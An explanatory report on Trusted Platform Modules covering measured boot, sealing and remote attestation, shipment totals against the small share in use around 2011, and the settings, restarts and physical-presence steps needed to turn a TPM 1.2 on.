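# Security chips shipped but left unused: the gap between installed and working Trusted Platform Modules

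## What a TPM does, and the steps between installed and in use

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor inside a computer. It holds cryptographic keys and records which software the computer has started. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification, and companies such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics make the chips. PC makers began fitting them in 2003. By September 2011, more than 500 million PCs had one, but most enterprises had not turned theirs on.

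Wilson (2011), in *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*, reported that a speaker at a conference sponsored by the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up. Nobody stood, although the room was full of people who implemented or promoted it. The 500 million is a round number from an interested party. eWeek's *Trusted Computing Fortifies Cyber-Defenses* credits it to Robert Thibadeau, chief scientist of Wave Systems, a company that sold tools for putting TPMs to use. But a much smaller number would still leave the question of why most of the chips, which buyers had paid for and had in their machines, went unused.

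### How the chip guards a disk key

Antivirus software runs on the machine it protects, so malware with the same privileges can switch it off, and malware in the firmware or the boot loader (the small program that loads the operating system) starts before it. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, give this as the reason for keeping a record of the machine's software outside main memory. Challener had worked on the first TPM at IBM, so the paper is partly a participant's account.

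The TPM's designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, and they made it a passive part that only responds to commands from software. *TCG Update for ISPAB* (Wiseman, 2004), a briefing to a US government advisory board, lists among common misconceptions the idea that the chip measures, monitors or controls anything. The PC's software takes the measurements and sends the results to the TPM, which cannot determine what that software measured.

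Suppose a company laptop has an encrypted disk that should unlock only if nobody has tampered with the start-up software. The laptop's TPM protects the disk key, because a thief could find a key stored in a file or try to guess a password used to generate it.

A TPM has very little memory, so it permanently keeps a storage root key and uses it to protect the other keys, which are stored outside the chip. When a program requests a new key, the TPM generates it, attaches a secret value that no other chip holds, encrypts the result and returns the ciphertext, which the program saves to disk. To use the key, the program sends the ciphertext back, and the TPM decrypts it internally and checks the secret value, so the ciphertext is useless on any other machine.

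The TPM stores the record of the start-up in platform configuration registers (PCRs). A current TPM has 24 of them. Software can only *extend* a PCR, which means sending the TPM a hash *m*, a short fingerprint of some piece of code. The TPM then replaces the PCR's old value with a hash of that value and *m* together, so software cannot set a PCR to a value of its choice.

PCR(new) = H( PCR(old) ‖ *m* )

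In version 1.2 of the specification, H is the SHA-1 hash function and the register holds 20 bytes. The register's final value depends on every hash that went into it and on their order.

During a *measured boot*, each piece of start-up code hashes the next piece and extends a PCR with the result before handing over control. On the laptop, a first block of firmware measures the rest of the firmware, the firmware measures the boot loader, and so on up to the operating system. If an attacker has altered the boot loader, the firmware records the altered code's hash before that code runs. The altered code can extend the register further, but if the hash function is sound, it is infeasible to find an input that would bring the register back to the good value. The first block is the weak point because nothing measures it. An attacker who could rewrite that block could send the TPM the hashes of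 the genuine software and start something else, so the PC maker has to write-protect it.

*Sealing* uses the TPM's keys and registers together. Software gives the TPM a secret and the PCR values required to release it. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Microsoft Windows, seals the key that unlocks the disk this way. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) lists what the required values cover by default, including the firmware image, the master boot record, the boot loader and BitLocker's own policies. Each time the laptop starts, the measurements accumulate and the TPM compares the result with the required values. If they match, Windows gets the key. Windows doesn't get the key if a thief has moved the disk to another machine, which has a different TPM, or if someone has altered the boot loader, which changes the PCR values.

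The TPM does not stop the altered boot loader from running, though; NSA describes it as an observer by design. A separate mechanism, Secure Boot, blocks unapproved code by having the firmware check the boot loader's signature before starting it. A thief with a probe may also be able to read the key as it travels from a separate TPM chip to the processor, so NSA recommends using a PIN in addition to the TPM. The comparison also cannot distinguish an attack from a legitimate firmware update, since both change the hashes. On TPM 1.2 machines, an administrator typically had to unseal such secrets before an update and seal them again afterwards.

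### Reporting to another machine

*Remote attestation* lets another machine, such as the company's network server, check the laptop. The server sends a random number, which software on the laptop passes to the TPM. The TPM combines it with the PCR values and signs the result with an identity key used only for this purpose. The laptop returns the signed report, called a quote. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old quote from when the laptop's measurements were still good. Because the PCRs hold only accumulated hashes, the laptop also sends an event log of the individual measurements.

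The server then has three things to establish, which Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, set out.

- The signature must lead back to a real TPM from a trusted maker. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key for this, and the maker can supply a certificate for it.
- The entries in the log must match the hashes of known components.
- Replaying the log must produce the values in the quote.

Replaying the log reveals edits to it, but not components that were never measured. Lacko and Švenda built their tracing tool because there was no scalable way to check that a log is complete.

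Sealing requires much less than this. The TPM compares today's values with values set earlier for the same laptop, so nobody has to know which software they represent. A server, by contrast, needs a list of good hashes, which would naturally come from the company that wrote the software. In 2024 the NSA found that few vendors published them.

### The versions

Arthur, Challener and Goldman (2015), in *History of the TPM*, date the first widely deployed version, 1.1b, to 2003. In June 2004, Wiseman listed IBM, HP and Fujitsu among the companies shipping PCs with it. Most PCs with Intel-compatible processors came with version 1.2 from 2005 on, and most of the history of unused chips concerns this version.

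The Trusted Computing Group published version 2.0 of the TPM specification in 2014. The specification contains code that compiles into a working TPM, which made it easier to run a TPM as protected code inside the main processor or chipset. A PC with this kind of TPM, usually called a firmware TPM, doesn't need a separate chip.

### Five rungs, from present to checked

The phrase "has a TPM" describes both a machine whose chip has never received a useful command and one that a server checks every morning. The steps below distinguish these cases, using the laptop as the example.

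| Rung | What has happened | What the laptop can do | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The maker has built in a TPM, whatever its settings | Report that it has one | Protect any key with it |
| Enabled and activated | Both of the TPM 1.2 settings are on | Record its start-up in the PCRs | Create TPM keys or seal the disk key |
| Owned, or provisioned | A person or the operating system has set up the owner password and the storage root key | Create keys and seal secrets, if a program requests it | Protect the disk, as long as no program does so |
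| In use by local software | A program such as BitLocker relies on the TPM | Withhold the disk key after an altered start-up | Prove its state to anyone else |
| Checked by a remote party | A server requests quotes and acts on them | Show the network what it started | Vouch for software that nobody measured |

Even when disabled, a TPM 1.2 can still perform some functions, including reporting its capabilities, hashing and extending PCRs, according to Microsoft's *TPM Fundamentals*. It can therefore record the start-up but cannot seal a key to that record. PC makers commonly shipped the chip turned off, and Osborn and Challener regard this as the biggest hindrance to the adoption of TPM 1.2, because most users never touch their firmware settings.

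Purchasing rules can also stop at this step. The US Defense Department has required TPMs in the computers it buys since 2014. According to the NSA, the department requires organizations only to buy the TPMs, not to use them. Separate configuration guides do require certain uses on many devices.

A TPM 1.2 that is switched on but has no owner accepts only a limited set of commands, which do not include creating or loading a key. According to Osborn and Challener, this restricted what firmware could do with the chip. The Trusted Computing Group had decided that applications running after start-up would handle ownership, so firmware writers had to assume the chip had no owner. Firmware starts first and most needs a hardware check, but it could only extend the PCRs and had no secure way of checking them.

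Turning a TPM on and taking ownership of it are separate steps. Microsoft's *Understand TPM Initialization*, which covers Windows 7, lists four combinations, including "owned but turned off". A machine can reach the third step and fall back when somebody changes a setting. Only a TPM that is both on and owned can help to secure the computer. Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals* describes later versions of Windows automatically bringing a TPM 1.2 to the enabled, activated and owned state. An owned TPM on a PC from 2008 therefore suggests that somebody took some trouble to set it up, while on a later PC it may mean only that Windows had started.

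The middle steps are even less distinct in TPM 2.0. The enabled and activated states do not apply, the chip is designed to be on by default, and the firmware has its own access to it alongside the user's. "Provisioned" is the better word for a 2.0 chip that is ready for use.

A manufacturer or an operating system's set-up routine can only make a TPM ready for work. "Just having hardware does nothing", as Arthur, Challener and Goldman put it, and the TPM reaches the fourth step, in use, only when a program sends it something to do. BitLocker alone is enough, even if the signing of quotes, the identity keys and most of the TPM's other functions stay idle for the life of the machine. A count of TPMs "in use" can therefore be accurate without showing how much of the chip's function anyone relies on.

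Unlike the earlier rungs, the fifth depends mostly on things outside the laptop. It requires an identity key backed by credentials, a server that requests and verifies quotes, a list of good hashes, and a rule for handling machines that fail. It does not strictly require disk encryption or any other everyday use from the fourth rung, since a server could check a laptop whose disk is unencrypted. In November 2024, two decades after the first chips shipped, NSA knew of no finished product that combined the required parts for continuous checking. Its own open-source project could collect quotes and measurements into a report for a remote appraiser but could not itself decide whether to let a machine onto the network.

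Attestation can also fail because of problems in the measurements themselves. Lacko and Švenda ran Linux systems in virtual machines and recorded the traffic between each system and a software TPM. They covered releases from 2020 to 2025 of systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions. The systems varied widely in how they used the TPM. Some systemd services produced inconsistent measurements, which prevents reliable attestation and automatic unlocking of an encrypted disk on the affected systems. A chip that is present, switched on, provisioned and active can therefore still fail at the top two rungs because of a fault in software outside the chip.

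The steps between installed and in use also matter for AI chips. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would build functions into these chips now, so that a government or another party could later check where a chip is, who holds it or what it is doing. These proposals assume that a function built into the hardware will be available when a rule requires it. The PCs of 2011 had the hardware for remote attestation, but an enterprise that wanted to use it still had to find the settings, keys, software and servers.

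## How many chips shipped and how few were used, 2003 to 2012

The Trusted Computing Group and its member companies published new shipment totals almost every year, and by 2012 the total had passed 600 million PCs. Nobody published comparable totals for chips in use. The evidence on use consists of one survey, one executive's estimate, a few named customers and many remarks from people in the industry. It shows that most of the chips sat idle, but the share in use remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

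### The shipment totals

The early totals came from chip makers and the Trusted Computing Group. Electronic Design's *Trust Your PC* (2004) cited a figure from the chip maker Atmel, and The Register's *Trusted computing a shield against worst attacks?* (2006) cited one from the group. The group later published more in its own papers, including *Replacing Vulnerable Software with Secure Hardware*, *Enterprise Security* and a short summary issued in April 2008. An Infineon press release (2008) quoted the market research firm IDC.

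Most of the figures from 2009 on come from Wave Systems. One is in a slide deck (Wave Systems, 2009), another in a submission to the US Commerce Department (Wave Systems, *Trusted Computing*, 2010), and a third in *Securing Data & Systems with Trusted Computing* (Berger, 2010). Brian Berger was an executive at Wave while also a director of the Trusted Computing Group. Computer Weekly's *2012* (2012) reports the group's claim for 2012.

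| Date | Total | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Over 5 million | Chips from one maker | Atmel, in Electronic Design |
| 2005 | About 20 million in that year | Computers shipped | Trusted Computing Group, in The Register |
| By early 2007 | Over 70 million | PCs shipped before Windows Vista used the chip | Trusted Computing Group |
| February 2008 | More than 150 million | Notebooks and desktops | IDC, quoted by Infineon |
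| April 2008 | Over 100 million in 2007 alone | PCs sold | Trusted Computing Group, citing market research |
| About 2008 | More than 100 million to date | Computers shipped | Trusted Computing Group |
| August 2009 | About 300 million | "Install base" of TPMs | Wave Systems |
| September 2010 | Over 350 million | PCs shipped | Wave Systems |
| December 2010 | 437.5 million for 2011 | PCs, projected | Berger |
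| September 2011 | More than 500 million | Computers | Thibadeau of Wave, in eWeek |
| 2012 | More than 600 million | PCs | Trusted Computing Group, in Computer Weekly |

Apart from Atmel's, nearly all of these figures are counts of machines, and none are counts of PC models. The analyst firm KuppingerCole repeated Wave's figure of 500 million but described it as chips delivered. Counting chips instead of machines makes little difference, since each PC has one chip.

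The figure of 100 million for all years together was probably out of date by the summer of 2008, when people were still repeating it, which would explain why it matches the figure for 2007 alone. The 70 million PCs shipped before Vista and the 100 million sold in 2007 add up to 170 million, which fits IDC's "more than 150 million" for February 2008.

Only the projected figures in the series exceed 400 million. Berger started from 350 million PCs in 2010 and assumed growth of 25 percent a year, giving 437.5 million for 2011 and 683,593,750 for 2013. He applied the same growth rate to embedded systems and network equipment. Nine months later, his colleague Thibadeau was already giving a figure of 500 million.

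IDC's forecasts were higher still, with more than 250 million TPMs expected to ship in 2010 alone, in over 90 percent of all notebooks and desktops. But the cumulative totals rose from 150 million in February 2008 to 350 million in September 2010, which is only about 77 million a year. Either the forecast was much too high or the cumulative totals were too low. No one seems to have kept a running count, since Trusted Computing Group's *Authentication* (2015) returned to "more than 500 million". It is safe to say that several hundred million TPMs had shipped by 2011, but none of these totals is reliable to the second digit.

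### What anyone knew about use

An IDC study from August 2006 predicted that most of the TPMs shipped over the next few years would remain inactive, according to a white paper's summary quoted by Koontz (2007) in *Free Rootkit with Every New Intel Machine*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. IDC had modelled the market and found little demand from users. Only the PC makers and the smallest security vendors were fully engaged, while Microsoft and the large security firms were "at best tepid". The industry quoted this conclusion much less than it quoted IDC's shipment forecasts. Koontz looked for large users and found a US Army purchasing rule, a restaurant chain, a Japanese drug company with 20,000 seats and a few others, but was "underwhelmed with hard numbers".

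Berger, speaking for the industry, also told The Register in September 2006 that many companies had bought PCs with the chip and had not turned it on.

The only survey from these years is an early 2008 study by the Aberdeen Group, a Boston research firm. The fullest account of it is *Building trust through strong digital identity* (2008), an article in Embedded Computing Design by a scientist at Wave. Respondents estimated that more than half of existing desktops and laptops already supported trusted computing, but Aberdeen found that enterprise awareness of the technology was still relatively low. Trusted Computing Blog summarised the study as finding that few enterprises had activated the hardware.

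SC Media reported percentages from the same study, but only for organisations that already used the TPM. Four out of five of them relied on it for logging in to PCs, authenticating users and securing the boot sequence, and two-thirds relied on it for full-disk encryption. The percentages don't show what share of all companies used the TPM, and a company with a pilot group of fifty laptops counts as much as one that used the chip across its whole fleet. Derek Brink, Aberdeen's research director for IT security, also found better security governance among companies that had activated their chips. This is hard to interpret, because a well-run IT department is more likely to activate them in the first place.

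Vigilance Security Magazine later reported, citing Aberdeen, that only a small fraction of the users of 300 million TPM computers had activated the chip, but it gave no percentage.

The percentage people remember comes from Steven Sprague, Wave's chief executive. In an article from about 2011, Dark Reading reported him as saying that, by industry consensus, no more than 1 to 2 percent of TPM chips were in use. Dark Reading also warned that there was no real way to count the TPMs that were turned on, and opened the article with a different claim, that by some estimates 99 percent were turned off. Sprague's number covers only chips in use, and the share turned on may have been well above that.

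### PwC and BASF

Two customers account for most of the machines that anyone could name as using their TPMs. The better documented is the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which moved the private keys that authenticate its staff from software storage into the TPM. Boudewijn Kiljan, an architect in its IT department, explained at an NSA conference, apparently the one in September 2010, that malware could steal keys stored in software from an employee's machine. IT World Canada reported from his talk that PwC had migrated about 35,000 people and expected to have all 150,000 on the TPM in about a year. Dark Reading's article gives 30,000, presumably an older figure.

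A year later, at the 2011 NSA conference, Sprague put the count at 85,000 seats. Gautam Muralidharan, a manager at PwC, told the same conference that the firm had started in 2009 and hoped to cover up to 80 percent of its users by the end of the fiscal year. In 2012 Sprague was still citing 85,000 to Computer Weekly, which is 57 percent of 150,000 users.

Conditions at PwC were about as favourable to TPM use as one could find. The firm already ran a system for issuing certificates, and eWeek reported that 95 percent of its laptops already contained a TPM. According to Muralidharan, USB tokens cost three times as much as the TPM, and smartcards twice as much. PwC still missed its own forecast by a wide margin, unless Sprague's figure for 2012 was out of date.

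BASF, the German chemical company, is a weaker example. According to Wilson, Sprague said that BASF was using the TPM "to provide self-encryption in about 80,000 devices". Self-encryption is normally done by a self-encrypting drive, a hard disk with its own encryption hardware, which the Trusted Computing Group covers in a separate specification. Lamandé (2013), in *Wave Completes 100,000 Seat Trusted Computing Deployment With BASF*, reported that BASF had chosen such drives for its laptops, and that Wave had by then installed its software on more than 100,000 of the company's machines. The 80,000 devices may therefore have been encrypted drives that Wave's software managed with little or no use of the TPM.

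Wave's and the group's other references have the same problem. Berger's case studies include Mazda's North American business, which used self-encrypting drives, and a Maryland school district that bought network access control, for which he lists no TPM. A third, the cash machine maker Diebold, did use the chip, but in cash machines. The Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* adds the 20,000-seat drug company that Koontz found, a technology firm with more than 2,000 field staff, a law firm with hundreds of people and the pizza chain Papa Gino's, with over 370 restaurants.

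### The arithmetic

One to two percent of 300 million machines is 3 to 6 million. The same share of the later total, 500 million, is 5 to 10 million.

PwC, BASF, the drug company and the technology firm together account for about 187,000 machines. This is 0.06 percent of 300 million, and 3 to 6 percent of the machines that Sprague's estimate implies. Reaching even the low end of that estimate, 3 million, would require another 33 rollouts the size of PwC's, or a very large number of small ones. Wave and the Trusted Computing Group had good reason to publicise big customers, yet they kept citing the same few. At the 2011 conference Neil Kittleson, who managed NSA's trusted computing portfolio, said that there were very few actual deployments, and therefore few enterprises that could vouch for the cost.

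If millions more people were using their TPMs, they were most likely using BitLocker. A company, or an individual with the right edition of Windows, could turn it on without buying anything from Wave or appearing in a case study. In Vista, BitLocker came only with the Ultimate and Enterprise editions. When Wave's figure stood at 500 million, KuppingerCole wrote that few users had activated BitLocker, but gave no number. Full-disk encryption was also a common use among the organisations in Aberdeen's survey. A count of BitLocker users in 2010 or 2011 would help more than any other single figure to settle whether these millions existed, but nobody seems to have published one.

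### What range the evidence supports

Sprague's commercial interests could have biased his estimate in either direction. According to Wave Systems' *Form 10-K* for 2010, the company sold software for setting up and managing TPMs and held a permanent seat on the board of the Trusted Computing Group. A low estimate suited its pitch that customers already owned the hardware and only had to switch it on. But telling buyers that 98 percent of TPM owners didn't use them would have done little to persuade them that the technology was established.

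His limited view of the market is a bigger worry. Wave could count its own customers, but it had no obvious way to count firms that turned on BitLocker themselves or used tools from Infineon and HP, so the estimate could easily be too low. The shortage of named deployments suggests that it could also be too high. And "industry consensus" may only mean that people in the industry had heard the same number from each other.

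The totals also include machines that people had thrown away, but this has a limited effect because most TPM PCs were fairly new. If a business PC lasts four years, everything shipped before September 2007 would be gone by September 2011. On the figures above, that is roughly 140 million of the 500 million. If 5 to 10 million chips were in use, all of them in surviving machines, the share would rise from 1–2 percent to 1.4–2.8 percent.

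The evidence fits a share in use of between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of the chips shipped by 2011, or very roughly one million to fifteen million machines. Sprague's figure of 1 to 2 percent falls inside that range but is also only a rough estimate. A share of 10 percent is unlikely, since it would mean that neither NSA's portfolio manager nor the vendors had noticed 50 million working machines. The evidence that a large majority of the chips were idle is much stronger. IDC predicted it in 2006, the Trusted Computing Group conceded in its own marketing that many organisations had not used the chip, and HP's firmware architect Lan Wong acknowledged to IT World Canada that customers had too often ignored it.

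### Did buyers not know, or not care?

Sprague blamed the low use on ignorance. He told Dark Reading that nine times out of ten, Wave's people had to explain to a company's information and security chiefs that the chip was already in their machines, and the reaction was "Really? On everything we have?" Aberdeen's finding of low awareness is consistent with his account. If he is right, educating buyers about the chips they already own should increase use.

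Two analysts in the same article thought buyers were making a reasonable choice. John Pescatore of Gartner argued that companies were moving towards devices and applications that employees chose for themselves, so a technology for locking down company hardware was "aiming way, way behind the duck". Adrian Lane of the research firm Securosis preferred desktop virtualization, where an employee's desktop runs on a central server. He considered it cheaper, easier to manage and more flexible than dedicated hardware, which ages quickly.

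Pescatore's argument is better as a forecast than as an explanation. Employees bringing their own phones and tablets to work might well make a company hesitate in 2011, and Kittleson conceded as much at the NSA conference. But it explains much less about 2006, when the same companies left the chip off in laptops they had chosen and owned. Lane's point about cost is stronger, although companies had already paid for the chip and what remained was the work of managing it. Wave Systems had told the Commerce Department in 2010 that there was "no cost to deploy the solution", but a year later Sprague estimated that a PC enabled for trusted computing might cost about $300 more than an ordinary one. PwC's savings don't refute Lane either, because PwC compared the TPM with tokens and smartcards, and a company content with passwords had no such expense to save.

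Lack of awareness does not easily explain why people who knew the chip well also had doubts about it. In January 2008, *Will end users ever generate pull-through demand for TPM?* (tcamilli, 2008) described a year and a half of trying to sell the TPM as a feature of business PCs. Outside military and government accounts, customers did not know what it was. But the post also said that "today, there isn't much benefit", and that better messaging would not help because too little software made the chip worth having. Similarly, nobody at the 2011 conference stood up for "ready to deploy". The audience was judging the chip's readiness rather than reporting its use, but more education would not have changed their answer.

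"Awareness" also has two meanings in these accounts. Sprague meant that executives did not know the chip was there. The Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* says that many IT managers were familiar with the chip but not with its application, and in SC Media the typical manager asks, "what can it do for me?" It is hard to tell whether this second kind of ignorance is separate from the chip's low value, because a busy manager has little reason to find out what the chip does if few programs use it.

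In 2008 Brink stressed low awareness as the explanation for the low use. But around 2013 he told SC Media that he was surprised at the modest adoption, and that it seemed "a question of commitment and will" rather than of waiting for the technology to mature.

More chips probably sat idle because they were of little value to the typical buyer than because buyers did not know they had them, though no survey covered this question directly. Neither reason explains the case of PwC, which knew it had the chips and wanted their features, but had reached little more than half of its users after two years of work. *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, an NSA paper, notes that several major vendors shipped the chip turned off under an opt-in policy. Wong said activation was not as simple as it could be, and Kiljan said the specification still described only manual activation.

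## How a TPM was turned on: settings, restarts and a person at the keyboard

A TPM 1.2 normally left the factory with two separate settings switched off. Turning it on usually took a person at the machine and at least one restart, and somebody then had to take ownership of it. This took a few minutes on one laptop, but a company with 30,000 laptops had to plan and pay for it as a project.

### Three settings, eight combinations

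The two settings are flags in the chip's permanent memory, called *disable* and *deactivated*. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 2 TPM Structures* (2005) gives "true" as the default for both. The two flags, along with whether the chip has an owner, allow eight combinations, which the group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003) numbers S1 to S8. In S1 the chip is enabled, active and owned, and all its functions are available. In S8, the recommended default state for delivery, it is disabled, inactive and unowned.

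Microsoft lists only four states in its guides, apparently because it counts a chip as "on" only if the chip is both enabled and active. The table matches the eight combinations to Microsoft's names and lists the work each one still required under the specification's rules.

| Enabled | Active | Owned | Microsoft's name | Work left before the chip is fully usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Owned and turned on | None |
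| Yes | Yes | No | Unowned and turned on | Take ownership, remotely if need be |
| Yes | No | Yes | Owned but turned off | Activate at the machine, restart |
| Yes | No | No | Unowned and turned off | Activate at the machine, restart, take ownership |
| No | Yes | Yes | Owned but turned off | Enable, remotely with the owner password or at the machine |
| No | Yes | No | Unowned and turned off | Enable at the machine, take ownership |
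| No | No | Yes | Owned but turned off | Enable, activate at the machine, restart |
| No | No | No | Unowned and turned off | Enable and activate at the machine, restart, take ownership |

A TPM listed as "owned but turned off" may be disabled, inactive or both. If it is only disabled, an administrator with the owner password can turn it on remotely, but if it is inactive, somebody has to be at the machine. An IT department therefore could not use an inventory based on Microsoft's four names to work out how many visits to plan.

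A disabled chip goes on extending its PCRs, but under the specification's list of commands, software cannot read them back or get random numbers from the chip. The chip keeps recording the start-up because enabling takes effect immediately, so the record has to be complete already if someone enables the chip in the middle of a session. For an inactive chip, the specification makes recording optional, since activation needs a restart and the restart wipes the PCRs anyway.

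In S5, a chip is enabled and active but has no owner. It accepts a limited set of commands, which includes reading the PCRs, getting random numbers and taking ownership. It does not accept commands to seal a secret or request a quote.

The 2003 document contradicts itself on whether an owner can be installed on an inactive chip. One passage says that it can, and that this is a major difference between inactive and disabled chips, but a later passage says that neither kind allows it. IBM's *tpm_activate Command*, a manual page for an administrator's tool, agrees with the first passage. The difference had little practical effect, because an inactive chip with an owner still could not load keys or seal anything.

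### The commands, and the one that waits for a restart

Software changes these settings by sending commands to the chip, each with its own condition. The conditions below come from the 2003 and 2005 documents and from the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2011), part of the last revision of the 1.2 specification.

| Command | What it does | What it requires | When it takes effect |
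|---|---|---|---|
| TPM_PhysicalEnable, TPM_PhysicalDisable | Enables or disables the chip | Physical presence | At once |
| TPM_OwnerSetDisable | Enables or disables the chip | The owner password | At once |
| TPM_PhysicalSetDeactivated | Activates or deactivates the chip | Physical presence, and a chip that is already enabled | At the next restart |
| TPM_SetTempDeactivated | Deactivates the chip for the current session | Physical presence or a separate operator password | At once, until the next restart |
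| TPM_SetOwnerInstall | Allows or blocks the taking of ownership | Physical presence, and a chip with no owner | At once |
| TPM_TakeOwnership | Sets the owner password and creates the storage root key | A chip that is on, has no owner and allows one | At once |
| TPM_OwnerClear | Removes the owner and the storage root key | The owner password | At once |
| TPM_ForceClear | Removes the owner and the storage root key | Physical presence | At once |

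The specification has two ways to turn the chip off because they serve different people. The chip's owner, typically a company's IT department, can enable or disable it with a password. The person at the machine can deactivate it for one session so that the computer does not disclose its identity.

The chip keeps two copies of the *deactivated* flag, one permanent and one temporary. At each full start it copies the permanent flag to the temporary one, and it checks only the temporary one when it receives a command. The person at the machine can set the temporary flag to "deactivated" immediately, but nothing can set it back until the next full start, so software running later in the session can't undo the user's choice. For the same reason, the first activation takes effect only after the machine restarts. Waking the computer from sleep is not enough, because the chip then restores its earlier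 temporary flags.

The activation command has no owner-password version. The 2003 document explains that the owner does not need one, since disabling the chip has the same result. This is true for turning a chip off, but without such a command the owner of an inactive chip cannot turn it on remotely.

Clearing a chip restores its factory defaults, which include both off settings. Microsoft advised administrators to clear the TPM when they recycled a computer, so the next user's IT department had to turn the chip on again.

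### Turning on one machine

The chip had to be enabled before it could be activated, because the activation command does not work on a disabled chip. The full sequence below is for a PC whose firmware listed the two settings separately and restarted after each change.

1. The user restarts the PC and presses a key to enter the firmware's set-up menu before the operating system loads.
2. The user finds the TPM setting and chooses to enable the chip. The firmware sends TPM_PhysicalEnable.
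3. The user saves the change, and the PC restarts.
4. The user enters the menu again and chooses to activate the chip. The firmware sends TPM_PhysicalSetDeactivated with the value "false".
5. The user saves and restarts again. The chip copies the permanent flag to the temporary one and is now active.
6. The operating system loads, and a program sends TPM_TakeOwnership.

The chip itself needs only the second of the two restarts, the one after activation. IBM's *tpm_enable Command* mentions no restart, while the page on activation says one is necessary. Firmware could therefore send both commands in a row and restart once, and some PCs combined them into a single setting. In Intel's guide to its D915GMH desktop board, the user presses F2 at the opening screen, opens the Advanced menu, selects Peripheral Configuration, sets "Trusted Platform Module" to "Enabled" and presses F10 to save. The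 PC then restarts into Windows, where a separate program from Infineon handles ownership.

None of these steps is difficult for someone who knows where the setting is, but each manufacturer put it in a different place. Microsoft's *Tip*, written for Windows 7 administrators, gives nearly the same steps as Intel's guide but warns twice that the details vary from system to system. An administrator with six models of laptop might therefore need six sets of instructions. Windows could not help, because, as the *Tip* adds, the TPM console and set-up wizard return an error if the chip is off.

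### Why it took a person

In the specification, physical presence is a signal from the computer to the TPM that someone has operated the hardware by hand. The signal could come from a switch, a jumper on the circuit board or a key on the keyboard. The Trusted Computing Group let manufacturers choose the method, provided that the signal was difficult or impossible for rogue software to fake.

The requirement exists mainly because a new chip has no owner and therefore no password to check. The first program to take ownership controls the chip. If software could both turn the chip on and take ownership, malware could do so before the user did, set its own password and keep the user from managing the chip. The 2003 document calls it "imperative" to protect an unowned TPM from remote software that might try this.

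The physical presence requirement also applies when the chip has an owner. If the owner forgets the password, the chip cannot recover it, but a person at the machine can clear the chip and start again. A person at the machine can also turn the chip off without knowing the password. Physical presence is therefore a second form of authority, and in these cases it overrides the password.

Very few PCs needed a special switch to prove that a person was present, because the firmware's set-up menu could serve as proof. The menu runs before the operating system, when ordinary malware is not running, and it responds to the keyboard. When the user makes a selection, the firmware sends the chip a command that sets a "physical presence" flag, then the command to enable or activate the chip. Before starting the operating system, the firmware can lock the flag until the next full start, so that malware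 running in Windows cannot set it.

Xian Ke makes a more practical argument in *Is anyone out there?*, a blog post from Microsoft's BitLocker team. It is easy to trick people into clicking on a video of a dancing baby, but much harder to trick them into changing a setting in a firmware menu.

This proof depends on the firmware being trustworthy, though. The TPM checks only a flag that the firmware sets, so an attacker who had replaced the firmware could set the flag with nobody in the room. The 2003 document says that the command allows a remote party to assert physical presence, and that its use is "heavily guarded".

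TPM_TakeOwnership does not itself require physical presence. Malware cannot take ownership while the chip is off, but once somebody has turned it on, any program able to send it commands can take ownership if nobody else has. A manufacturer could prevent this by using TPM_SetOwnerInstall to ship a chip that was on but did not accept an owner. Somebody would then have to visit the machine before the chip could be given an owner, and that visit was the main thing a buyer would want to avoid.

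The requirement was especially awkward for servers. TechTarget's *How and when to enable hardware-based TPM security on servers* (2013) told administrators that they had to go to the data centre to enable the TPM, because servers shipped with it disabled and did not allow remote changes to its state. The specification is less strict and lets an owner enable or disable the chip remotely with the password, but the advice was right for a new server with no owner yet.

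### A request that waits for the next restart

When Microsoft designed BitLocker for Windows Vista, the set-up wizard could not turn the TPM on. At best, according to Ke, a member of the BitLocker team, it could have referred users to the firmware section of their motherboard manual. Ke thought people should be able to use a TPM without understanding firmware, but should still choose whether to turn it on. Ke and others on the team worked with PC industry partners on a standard way for the operating system to send the firmware a request to turn the TPM on.

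The result was the *Physical Presence Interface*. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Physical Presence Interface Specification FAQ* (2007) describes how version 1.0 worked. The operating system left a request in the firmware, for example to enable and activate the TPM. At the next restart, the firmware showed a screen describing the request and asking for permission. The user pressed one key, and the firmware sent the commands.

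The user no longer had to find the setting, but the procedure was still fairly long. Microsoft's *Windows Trusted Platform Module Management Step-by-Step Guide*, written for Vista, starts with an administrator opening the TPM console and clicking "Initialize TPM". The wizard asks for a restart, the firmware shows its prompt, and the user accepts and logs in again. Windows Defender, Microsoft's security program, blocks the wizard from resuming, so the administrator has to unblock it from an icon in the corner of the screen before setting the owner password. In Windows 7 the BitLocker wizard started this process itself if the chip was not ready.

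An IT department could skip much of this by sending the request with a script, which the Vista guide mentions but does not explain. Employees then only had to answer the firmware's prompt. The prompt might still puzzle them, because it appeared on an unfamiliar text screen before Windows started and concerned a chip most of them had never heard of. The FAQ promised "a simple and consistent set of user interfaces" across manufacturers, but Microsoft's guide says the prompts and wording varied.

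Accepting the prompt was also weaker evidence of a real decision than changing the setting in the menu had been. Someone who opens a firmware menu and looks for the TPM setting presumably wants to change it, while someone who presses a key at an unexpected screen may only want to start work. Malware with administrator rights could also leave a request, and Ke concedes in the post that a dancing baby could turn on the TPM if the user gave permission.

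The Trusted Computing Group did not require manufacturers to include the interface, but Microsoft required it for Vista PCs. On a PC with older firmware, the Vista wizard stopped and referred the user to the manufacturer's documentation, the outcome Ke had wanted to avoid. Most PCs with a TPM that shipped before Vista would have needed a firmware update to use the interface. Linux support came later, in August 2012 according to the kernel's *sysfs driver ppi* documentation. Stefan Berger's *Support for TPM Physical Presence Interface* (2015) added the interface to the open-source firmware SeaBIOS, so that an administrator could send a numbered request, such as 7 for "disable and deactivate", without opening a menu.

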